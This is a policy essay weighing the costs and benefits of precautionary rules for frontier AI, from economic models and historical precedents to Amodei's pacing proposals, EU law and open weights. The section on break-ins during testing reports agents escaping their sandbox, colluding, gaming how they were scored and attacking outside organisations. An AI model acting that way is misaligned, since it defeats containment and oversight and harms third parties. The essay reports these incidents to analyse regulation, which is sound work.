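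In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones uses the value of life to ask how much a country should pay for safety. He starts from the pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Valuing a life at $10 million implies that each person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than output per head.

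In most of the cases he tried, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified even if future generations counted for nothing. It was not justified where the risk was low and the spending did little to reduce it. His baseline rests on a guess that half the risk is avoidable and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable risk.

Jones's minimum budget, one per cent of American GDP, is about $290 billion a year, so the $150 billion delay would use about half of it. The government should compare delay with other ways to spend the money. If $10 billion of vaccine capacity would reduce the danger from pathogens as much as the delay, the capacity is the better precaution.

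### Option value

Some decisions are worth postponing even when going ahead looks good on average. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed this for a wilderness that a developer wants to build on. If people may later learn that the wilderness is more valuable than they thought, leaving it alone has extra value because only that choice lets them use what they learn.

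Publishing a model's weights is a similar decision. Suppose, using invented values, that publication brings a gain of 10 this year. From next year, it brings a further gain of 50 if the model is harmless (an 80% chance) or a loss of 100 if it is not (a 20% chance).

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 + (0.8 × 50) − (0.2 × 100) = 30 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then publish | (0.8 × 50) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 |
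| Wait a year, learn the truth, publish only if harmless | 0.8 × 50 = 40 |

Publishing now has a positive value, but waiting is better if the year's research settles whether the model is harmful. Economists call the difference between 40 and 20 the *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. If researchers have less than an even chance of detecting a harmful model, the developer should publish now.

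The argument depends on irreversibility as well as uncertainty and a chance to learn. If the company offered the model as a service that it could withdraw next year if the news was bad, releasing now would be worth 10 + 40 = 50, more than any other choice. Option value is therefore a much stronger reason to delay publishing weights than to delay a service.

The chance to learn more about a risk does not always justify early caution. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a product whose use may cause damage later, while scientists gradually learn how much. The prospect of better information may lead people to use less now, so that they can still act on bad news, or to use more now, because they expect to correct course in time.

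"Scientific Progress and Irreversibility", by Gollier, Jullien and Treich, finds that scientific progress leads to earlier prevention only if people's prudence, meaning how much they save against an uncertain future, is more than twice their aversion to risk. In the form of utility that economists use most, this condition holds only if γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, is below 1. Many economists think it is higher. Gollier and Treich later wrote that the general advice to stay more flexible when uncertainty is greater has a "weak economic basis".

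Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone builds. Hanemann (1985) called this "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value*. The assumption is natural for a forest, which ecologists can study while it stands, but whether it holds for AI is the main point in dispute.

### If learning comes from waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that waiting provides information about a new technology's risks. In their model, each industry chooses when to switch to a technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the damage grows with the technology's power, and some industries will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, regardless of how many industries have adopted the technology.

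In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. If the disaster strikes, half of the industries that have adopted the technology by then would be unable to stop using it, at a cost of one to five times their output. The best policy is to start with the least dangerous uses and speed up adoption later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

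A more powerful technology should spread more slowly, even though it offers more, because it does more damage if it goes wrong. When growth is fast, most of the benefits also lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses relatively little.

Private firms move too quickly in this model because they ignore harm to others. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use in each industry according to the harm it could do, or keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until a set date. Neither is much like a pre-release review. If they are right, holding every AI model for 88 days and then allowing any use would miss most of the benefit of caution, which comes from keeping services such as schools or power grids from depending on the technology too soon.

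Their result relies heavily on the assumption that learning requires only time. They acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning, and that nobody knows the values of the main parameters.

### If learning comes from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reversed that assumption. In his model, people discover a harm only by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Delaying adoption therefore postpones learning about harms as well as the benefits.

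A two-year version of his model with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Full use brings a benefit of 1 a year, but there is a 27% chance that the technology is harmful and full use also does damage of 4 a year. If there is no prospect of learning more about the harm, nobody should use the technology, because the expected result of full use is 1 − (0.27 × 4), or −0.08 a year.

| | Harm shows up only in use | Laboratory tests settle the question within a year |
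|---|---|---|
| Society can stop using it | Use it everywhere at once (0.65) | Wait for the tests (0.73) |
| Society cannot stop using it | Start with about 45% of full use (0.08) | Wait for the tests (0.73) |

In the top left cell, society accepts a small expected loss in the first year to learn whether the technology is safe to use in the second. If nobody can reverse adoption, a limited trial is better, because society can learn from it without committing everyone. Irreversibility is also a reason to limit use when harm seems unlikely. If the chance of harm were 20%, full use would look worthwhile from the start, but about two-thirds of full use would be better.

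Whether delay helps or hurts depends on the kind of harm. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to judge without real-world use. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a chatbot writes a good essay, but not whether pupils will stop learning to write once they all have one.

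The risk of AI giving dangerous biological help is different because experts can test for it before release, and learning about it from use would mean waiting for someone to make a pathogen. If the damage in the example were 10,000 instead of 4, using the technology to learn would make sense only if the chance of harm was below about 0.02%. Gans applied his argument mainly to job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and treated catastrophic risk as a concern about later systems.

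A government can therefore accept both models for different dangers. It could hold back an AI system until specialists have tested it for weapons and loss-of-control risks, then let people use it and watch closely for effects on work and schools. Limiting access would let the government learn something from use with less commitment. In Business & Finance, Gans advised running small experiments and making adoption easier to reverse.

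### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for becoming richer. His simple model leaves out learning and assumes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He values a year of life in the United States at about six times a year's consumption, so the yearly risk is equivalent to losing 1% × 6, or 6%, of consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so in the model people should continue with AI.

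But as they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, and how soon that happens depends on γ.

| | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How long to run the AI | 40 years | 4.5 years |
| Consumption by the end | 55 times as high | 1.57 times as high |
| Chance of extinction along the way | 33% | 4% |

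If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the cost is 12% and people should never start, whichever value of γ is right. Experts' estimates of the risk differ by far more than a factor of two, so a government cannot use the model to decide what to do. The model does show that a modest improvement in safety could be very valuable.

Jones's second version of the model has a one-off risk and lets AI extend life. With γ at 2 and without any life extension, people should accept at most a 4.9% chance of extinction for 10% growth. Even infinite consumption would raise that limit only to 7.1%, because consumption can improve a life only so much. If AI also halved the death rate, the limit for 10% growth would rise to 29%. Two people who agree on the risk should therefore disagree sharply about caution if one expects AI to cure diseases and the other expects it mostly to make goods cheaper.

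Jones's *The AI Dilemma* left out the possibility of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, and the corrected version favours a pause in some cases where the original did not.

### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom's paper is the most developed argument against long delays. He considers only the interests of people alive today, and compares AI to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. On average, people have about 40 years left. If a superintelligent AI could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they might live another 1,400 years. Launching it would then lengthen the average life even if the risk of killing everyone were as high as about 97%, because a 3% chance of another 1,400 years averages out to 42 years.

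That compares launching now with never launching. If safety research reduces the risk while people wait, the best plan is usually to wait until the risk has fallen to:

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1 in 40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one (1 in 1,400), and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls, compounded continuously. Beyond this point, the deaths during another year of waiting outweigh the gain in safety. Under the formula, it is best to launch once the chance of extinction is below about 19% if research cuts the risk by 10% a year, or below 3.4% if research halves it each year.

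His formula gives these waiting times:

| Risk at the start | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

The longest waits make sense when safety progress is moderate, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress soon makes it unnecessary. Bostrom expects progress to be fastest just after developers have a finished system to study, so he favours reaching that stage quickly and then pausing for months or perhaps a few years before full deployment. On this point he is close to supporters of pre-release review. He also found that tests make a pause more valuable if decision-makers will act on the results.

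The high tolerance for risk comes from the 1,400-year life expectancy. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the acceptable risk of an immediate launch would fall from 97% to 33%. Counting future generations would lower it much further, since extinction would prevent them from ever living, while a ten-year delay would hardly affect them. Bostrom leaves that view for later work and does not present his results as policy advice. He also points out that a medical breakthrough without superintelligence would justify a longer wait, because fewer people would die in the meantime.

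Delaying superintelligence also leaves other dangers in place. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay reduces the total risk of extinction if AI is the largest part of it, but could increase the total if engineered diseases and other technologies are more dangerous and a well-behaved AI would have protected people from them.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. If it comes too early, people may conclude it was pointless and refuse a later one that matters. Paperwork may crowd out real safety work, or development may move to less careful countries. These are mostly objections to moratoriums, but the one about paperwork applies equally to a badly designed review.

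### The drug lag

Medicine has the longest record of the harm caution can do. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman studied the 1962 law that required drug companies to prove that their products worked. Introductions of new drugs had fallen from more than 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year after it. He blamed the law for the drop and found little sign that it had protected patients from useless drugs. He estimated that its net cost to consumers was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

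Around the same time, the pharmacologist William Wardell showed that many medicines reached British patients years before they reached American patients, and the phrase "drug lag" came into common use.

Critics replied that many of the missing drugs would have been minor variations on existing ones. They also noted that innovation had slowed in countries without the law. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas examined this point by comparing the United States with Britain. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. The law probably caused a good part of the American decline, but not all of it.

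Delay also spared Americans some harm. Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s because it had damaged some patients' eyes. Other drugs of the same type proved safe and effective, so American patients did lose something by waiting for them, though less than Wardell estimated for practolol.

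The best direct comparison of harms and benefits looks at the faster drug reviews that fees paid for from 1992. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to new drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. As an upper limit on the harm, they counted every year of life lost to drugs that regulators approved in this period and later withdrew, which came to about 56,000. On these figures, the slower reviews had caused the loss of more years of life than they saved.

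This is good evidence that a regulator can be too slow, but it does not show that the review itself was a mistake. The faster system still required companies to prove safety and efficacy, which is an encouraging precedent for AI. The figures also come from medicine, where even a bad mistake harms a limited number of patients before doctors notice, while a single AI catastrophe could outweigh decades of gains from faster review.

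### Japan's nuclear shutdown

After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Japan gradually shut down all its nuclear reactors and replaced their output mostly with imported fossil fuels. Electricity prices rose, in some regions by more than a third. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) examines what happened to people who could no longer afford to heat their homes properly.

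Prices rose by different amounts in different regions, so the study could separate the effect of price from that of the weather. People used less electricity where it became more expensive, and more of them died in very cold weather. The study's estimate is at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of the population. The evacuation around the plant caused about 1,230 deaths, and the radiation caused hardly any. The study concluded that the precaution had probably killed more people than the accident.

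The Japanese government should have considered the deaths from cold. But the shutdown's benefit was a lower chance of another accident, since it could not have prevented the one that had already happened. The study did not estimate that benefit, so the comparison does not settle whether the shutdown was worthwhile. The government could have kept some of the safety benefit and avoided many of the deaths by helping poor households with their heating bills.

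The closest equivalent for AI would be a hold on a model people already rely on, such as the withdrawal of Fable 5. A review before first release carries less of this danger, because nobody has yet given up an older tool for the new model.

### Late lessons from early warnings

The European Environment Agency collected cases of the opposite mistake in two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001 and 2013. Asbestos is again the clearest case. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, described the harm done by asbestos dust in 1898, but the Netherlands did not ban the material until 1993. In 1965, the link between asbestos and the cancer mesothelioma was plausible but unproven. A Dutch study cited in the first volume estimated that a ban that year would have prevented 34,000 deaths and illnesses and saved about €19 billion in compensation and building work.

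The second volume includes the case of leaded petrol. Scientists warned at a public meeting in Washington in 1925 that lead from car exhausts could slowly poison whole cities. Manufacturers answered that there was no proof and no good substitute, and American drivers went on buying leaded petrol for at least another half-century.

These histories show that waiting for certainty can do great harm, but not how often early warnings are right, because the agency chose cases in which they were. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner addressed this problem in the second volume by examining 88 alarms that critics of precaution had called false. They judged only four to be clearly false, including the swine flu alarm of 1976, when the United States vaccinated people against an epidemic that never came. Many of the others involved real risks or questions that scientists had not settled.

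Four false alarms out of 88 cases is low, but Hansen and Tickner did not count a case as a false alarm while the science was unsettled, and a restriction can be costly in the meantime. A risk can also be real but too small to justify the restriction. The two volumes are therefore better evidence against ignoring warnings than for any particular precaution.

The break-even rule also applies differently to frontier models than to asbestos and lead. Asbestos and lead did steady damage for decades, so each year of earlier action would have saved a predictable number of lives. A three-month review of a model usually prevents nothing, but it might occasionally prevent a disaster.

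### The innovation argument and the reply to it

Supporters of permissionless innovation think that regulators systematically underestimate what society loses through delay, because people notice accidents but don't protest about products that never appeared. Adam Thierer has argued for more than a decade that a society that bases policy on fear of the worst cases will never see the best ones. In May 2025 he told a congressional committee that the large number of AI bills, most of them in the states, threatened American leadership in the field.

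Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, made a similar case in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They expected precaution to slow adoption, raise prices and weaken the countries that practised it.

Lost growth may be the largest of these costs. If AI would add half a percentage point a year to economic growth, a rule that makes every model three months late without changing the pace of progress leaves the economy about 0.125% smaller at any given date than it would otherwise be. In the United States, that is around $36 billion a year. A rule that cuts AI's contribution to 0.4 points a year leaves the economy about 3% smaller after 30 years, and the gap keeps growing. Thierer's argument is therefore much stronger against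 rules that slow development than against a short, predictable wait.

There is fair evidence that regulation can suppress new products. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in 2022 that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after Europe's privacy law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo in which patents on medical implants fell by 35% when companies feared courts would extend their liability. Both cases suggest that companies respond strongly to legal uncertainty, though neither involved a catastrophic risk or a review before release. A vague duty to prove safety could have the same effect on small AI developers.

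The usual reply is that people adopt a technology more readily when they trust it. In 2025, the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, and 70% thought AI needed regulation. But 66% already used AI regularly, so evidently many people use it without trusting it much. The survey is better evidence that the public wants rules than that rules would increase use.

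Trust may matter more to businesses, which have to answer for mistakes. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. A hospital that can't insure itself against a model's errors has a good reason not to use it. Gans notes an argument by Agrawal and colleagues that clearance before release could help by giving customers an assurance of safety they could not easily get themselves.

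Accidents can also set an industry back further than a review would have. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because officials said the company had withheld information about the accident, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. The failure was extremely expensive for the company, but it did not stop the technology. Waymo, a competitor that had expanded more cautiously, kept its permits and continued to grow.

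Safety rules and safety fears can direct innovation as well as reduce it. Galasso and Luo, whose work on implants supports Thierer, found in a separate study that manufacturers of medical scanners developed more technology to limit radiation after reports of patient overdoses. AI companies would probably respond similarly if better monitoring or filters got their models through review sooner.

Opponents of precaution can cite the withdrawal of Fable 5 in 2026, and supporters can cite OpenAI's cyber incident that year, which came days before the bill to let the government shut models down. A developer that wants to avoid such rules has a strong interest in preventing the next incident, even if that means launching later.

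## Development that a release rule does not reach

OpenAI could not have prevented its July 2026 incident by launching later, because the agents involved were still in testing. A rule that applies only at release would not have covered them. It also would not cover a model that a company keeps for its own staff, or one that a foreign developer publishes for anyone to download. To cover these cases, a government would have to apply precaution earlier in development or gain some influence abroad.

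### Break-ins during testing

OpenAI's agents escaped the test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during the company's own tests and attacked three outside organisations. Neither company was deciding whether to release anything at the time.

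A release rule could even make such accidents more common, because it requires developers to run more tests of dangerous abilities. Suppose, for illustration, that each evaluation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in an escape. A developer that runs 100 evaluations a year would have about a 10% chance of at least one escape, and one that runs 500 would have about a 39% chance. A law that requires tests should therefore probably also cover how developers contain those tests. Biosafety rules similarly apply to a laboratory that handles a dangerous virus whether or not it ever sells a product.

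Companies also use their models internally, often for a long time. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it. During such a period, someone could steal the model, and staff may rely on it to review security or help design its successor. When a public product goes wrong, customers and journalists notice and the company usually has to respond. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use has no such check, although it shapes what the public gets later.

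A long review before release makes this problem slightly worse. During an 88-day wait, only the company's staff would have the new model, so the public would know less about what the best models can do.

California already requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that reports on internal use cover the model's capabilities, the company's uses for it, the safeguards, and who is responsible for them. Some of this information would help attackers or competitors, so a company could give the regulator a fuller version than it publishes. A regulator that read the report would at least know that a powerful model existed, but would need separate authority to restrict its use.

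### The EU's research exemption

The EU's AI Act may not cover the 2026 break-ins. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. He thought it a stretch to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes.

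The Commission accepts part of this argument. An anonymous official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing. But the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

The Act's text partly supports each side. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that attacks a real company is acting in the real world. However, the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an accidental break-in. Pistillo treats the wider question of internal deployment as open. A second exemption, in Article 2(6), covers models that developers build and use solely for scientific research. A company that uses a model to design its next product would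 find it hard to claim that scientific research was its only purpose.

The two companies first volunteered documents to the Commission's AI Office. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. It asked, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies.

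Even if the Commission's reading prevails, the Commission could act only after an escape, and perhaps only after one that affected Europe. The law would work as an incident trigger, which would come too late if the first serious incident were the catastrophe. A legislature that wanted precaution would have to narrow the exemption. It could, for example, require developers above the computing threshold to have an outsider inspect their containment before they test cyber abilities, while still exempting university researchers who work with small models.

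Liability law is also unsettled. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left when the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. In the United States, a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

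### Amodei's plan to slow development

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has published the most detailed plan from a developer for rules on development itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of AI agents. It did little damage, but he thought a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months, causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

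Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He thinks today's models are worth studying, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom similarly holds that safety research goes fastest once there is an advanced system to study.

His September plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would then seek an agreement with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he set out principles for legislation. Under these, the developer of a frontier model would have to:

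- assess the risks whenever it starts to train the model or use it internally, as well as before release
- submit to tests by a government agency or licensed outsiders, with the government able to block training as well as release
- admit embedded evaluators, who would check that safety practices work as the company describes
- wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one
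- stop at certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

In *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Parekh (2026) describes the testing and threshold principles together as close to a licence to train. He says Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a limit on computing power because thresholds reward a company for making its models safer.

The waiting period is the newest idea. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The table shows the most each wait could slow a company that normally finishes a model every 65 days, OpenAI's recent average, if no work on the next model can begin until the wait is over.

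| Wait | Days per model | Models per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 5.6 |
| 14 days | 79 | 4.6 |
| 60 days | 125 | 2.9 |
| 90 days | 155 | 2.4 |

The real effect would be much smaller, because staff could keep working with the previous model and only significant advances would trigger the wait. A waiting period also doesn't require the company to show that the model is safe. Anthropic's staff may use a new model for safety and security work during the 14 days, and the benefit depends on what they find and whether the company acts on it. Evaluators might struggle to enforce the distinction between safety research and work on the next model, since fixing a fault in shared software can help both.

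Some researchers doubt that self-improvement is as close as Anthropic suggests. In *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, a June 2026 article in Scientific American, the computer scientist Mark Riedl dismissed the subject as a "hype train", and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa thought that AI writing more code showed only that it was useful. If they are right, new models would contribute little to their successors, so the waiting period would have few drawbacks but would also add little safety.

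SB 27, a California bill of December 2026, would make a similar wait compulsory. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026), the bill would apply to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research. For a set period after finishing a model, these developers could test and sell it but not use it to automate AI research. The bill would also limit the share of their computing power they could use for such research. Lifland and his co-authors support the bill because they think it could slow AI development, and they have advised one of its sponsors.

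Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). It has also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. These steps put the companies at a disadvantage against close competitors, and they show that a developer can stop at the training stage. But Parekh notes that Amodei calls Anthropic's steps experiments, so the company can end them when it likes.

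### A ban until there is consensus

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers.

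| Proposal | Who bears the burden? | What would discharge it? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | No one formally. The evaluators check the company's claims | Nothing, since they can report a problem but not stop a project | The company |
| Amodei's waiting period | The developer, but only to wait | The passage of 60 to 90 days | The legislature, in advance |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | In practice, the developer | Safety and security that match the model's abilities | A government agency |
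| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Anyone who wants to build superintelligence | Scientific consensus and strong public support | The statement names no one |

The Statement takes the strong version of the precautionary principle further than any approval law discussed so far. It also has an element of responsible innovation, because the public could refuse superintelligence even if every scientist thought it safe. Amodei wants society to have a say and sees more time for public debate as a benefit of slowing down, but none of his five principles lets the public decide.

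The Statement would be hard to turn into law. Someone would have to judge when scientists agreed, and many of the relevant scientists work for the companies that want to build the technology. If the only way to learn whether superintelligence is controllable is to build it, the consensus may never come. A regulator also wouldn't know in advance which training run would produce a superintelligence. Companies could approach it through a series of models, each slightly better than the last. A government that adopted the ban would therefore need capability thresholds well short of superintelligence, and would have to solve many of the same measurement problems as under Amodei's plan.

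Amodei considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Under the Statement, developers would not make that judgment. Amodei's plan will probably satisfy people who trust the leading companies to recognise when they should stop. Those who lack that trust will want the default to be that nobody builds superintelligence. A ban of unknown length would mean forgoing far more of AI's benefits than a review of a few months would.

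### Whether companies should set the pace

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei meant what he wrote in September but objected to letting the AI industry regulate itself. He thought each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise any that got in its way.

Karpf's best argument is about the embedded evaluators. Amodei had cited the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf pointed out that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that power, he expected AI evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client Enron. He also asked who would pay them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so evaluators on ordinary salaries would be tempted to apply.

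The November essay answers some of this. Amodei now wants a public agency that could stop Anthropic's own training runs. He also wants federal law to let states go further, and says that following the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points, although he considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. These proposals suggest that the aim is not to escape regulation.

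But until a legislature acts, Karpf's objection applies to everything Anthropic has done. The company chose a waiting period less than a quarter as long as the shortest one its chief executive recommends for the law, and no outsider could object. The White House accord has a similar weakness, since it promises independent audits but lets companies decide what to do about the results. A legislature could fix much of this by having a public body appoint and pay the evaluators, and by letting the evaluators refer problems to an agency that can stop the work.

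Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody has settled what "pacing" means or how to enforce it. He expects governments to try it anyway, and worries that they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one.

### Open weights

The case for precaution is strongest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because nobody can undo the release. Users can also remove the model's safeguards cheaply. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article from the European think tank CFG, cites research in which removing a model's safety training cost as little as $200. In the earlier option-value example, waiting a year was worthwhile for published weights but not for a service that the company could withdraw.

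Restricting publication also seriously harms researchers who study open-weight models, small firms that adapt them, and other users such as hospitals. A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to another company can run an open-weight model on its own computers. It can also keep using the model whatever the developer later decides, whereas Fable 5's customers lost access when Anthropic switched the model off.

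A government could reduce these drawbacks by delaying publication rather than forbidding it. It might allow a developer to publish weights once a closed model of similar ability had been on sale for six months without causing serious harm. If open-weight models already trail closed ones by four months, this would delay them by only two more. The closed model's record would be imperfect evidence, because its filters would have been on throughout, so the regulator should also ask what happened when testers removed them.

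No national rule can do much about foreign publishers. Someone in Ohio can download a Chinese model as easily as an American one, and the best open-weight models are now Chinese. A government could stop local websites from hosting the files and local businesses from using them. That would reduce ordinary use but would do little to stop a criminal who already had a copy.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the danger, but only at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are the obvious example because foreign developers need them to train models. Even a domestic rule is uncertain under American law. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that the Court's rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

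A restriction on American publishers alone would reduce risk only if they would otherwise publish something more dangerous than what is already available from abroad. If the best Chinese open-weight model were two months behind the American one, the restriction would delay access to that level of capability by about two months. That may be long enough to repair a known flaw in widely used software, but not to build up a country's capacity to make vaccines.

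### Whether delay helps less careful developers

A common argument against all these rules is that a careful developer that slows down will lose its lead to a less careful one. Among companies in the same country, this is mostly an argument against voluntary restraint. Amodei acknowledges that six weeks is a long time when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic may fall behind if it waits alone, but a law that makes every company wait need not change their order. Companies also cannot easily agree to slow down together without the government's help, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

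China is a harder case, because American law does not bind its developers. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. An 88-day review would take up a quarter to a half of that lead, but only in the models that customers can buy. American companies would continue to develop new models during the review, so their lead in development would barely change.

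A rule that slows development itself could gradually eliminate the American lead over China. The outcome depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American progress. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slower American development would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. The table shows how long a nine-month lead would last if both countries had been progressing at the same speed before the slowdown.

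| How much the rule slows American progress | If Chinese progress is unaffected | If Chinese progress slows by half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45 months | 90 months |
| 50% | 18 months | 36 months |

In the top left cell, American developers make 0.8 months of progress each month while Chinese developers make one, so the lead shrinks by 0.2 months each month and lasts 45 months. These speeds are invented, and AI that improves itself could make both countries' progress much less steady. The table still suggests that a modest slowdown for a year or two would not necessarily end the lead, while a long and severe one probably would.

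The argument also assumes that the country in front is the more careful one. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek partly support this, because DeepSeek's model complied with far more malicious requests than American models did. But American companies ran the tests that ended in break-ins in 2026. A lead improves safety only if the leading country uses some of it to make its models safer.

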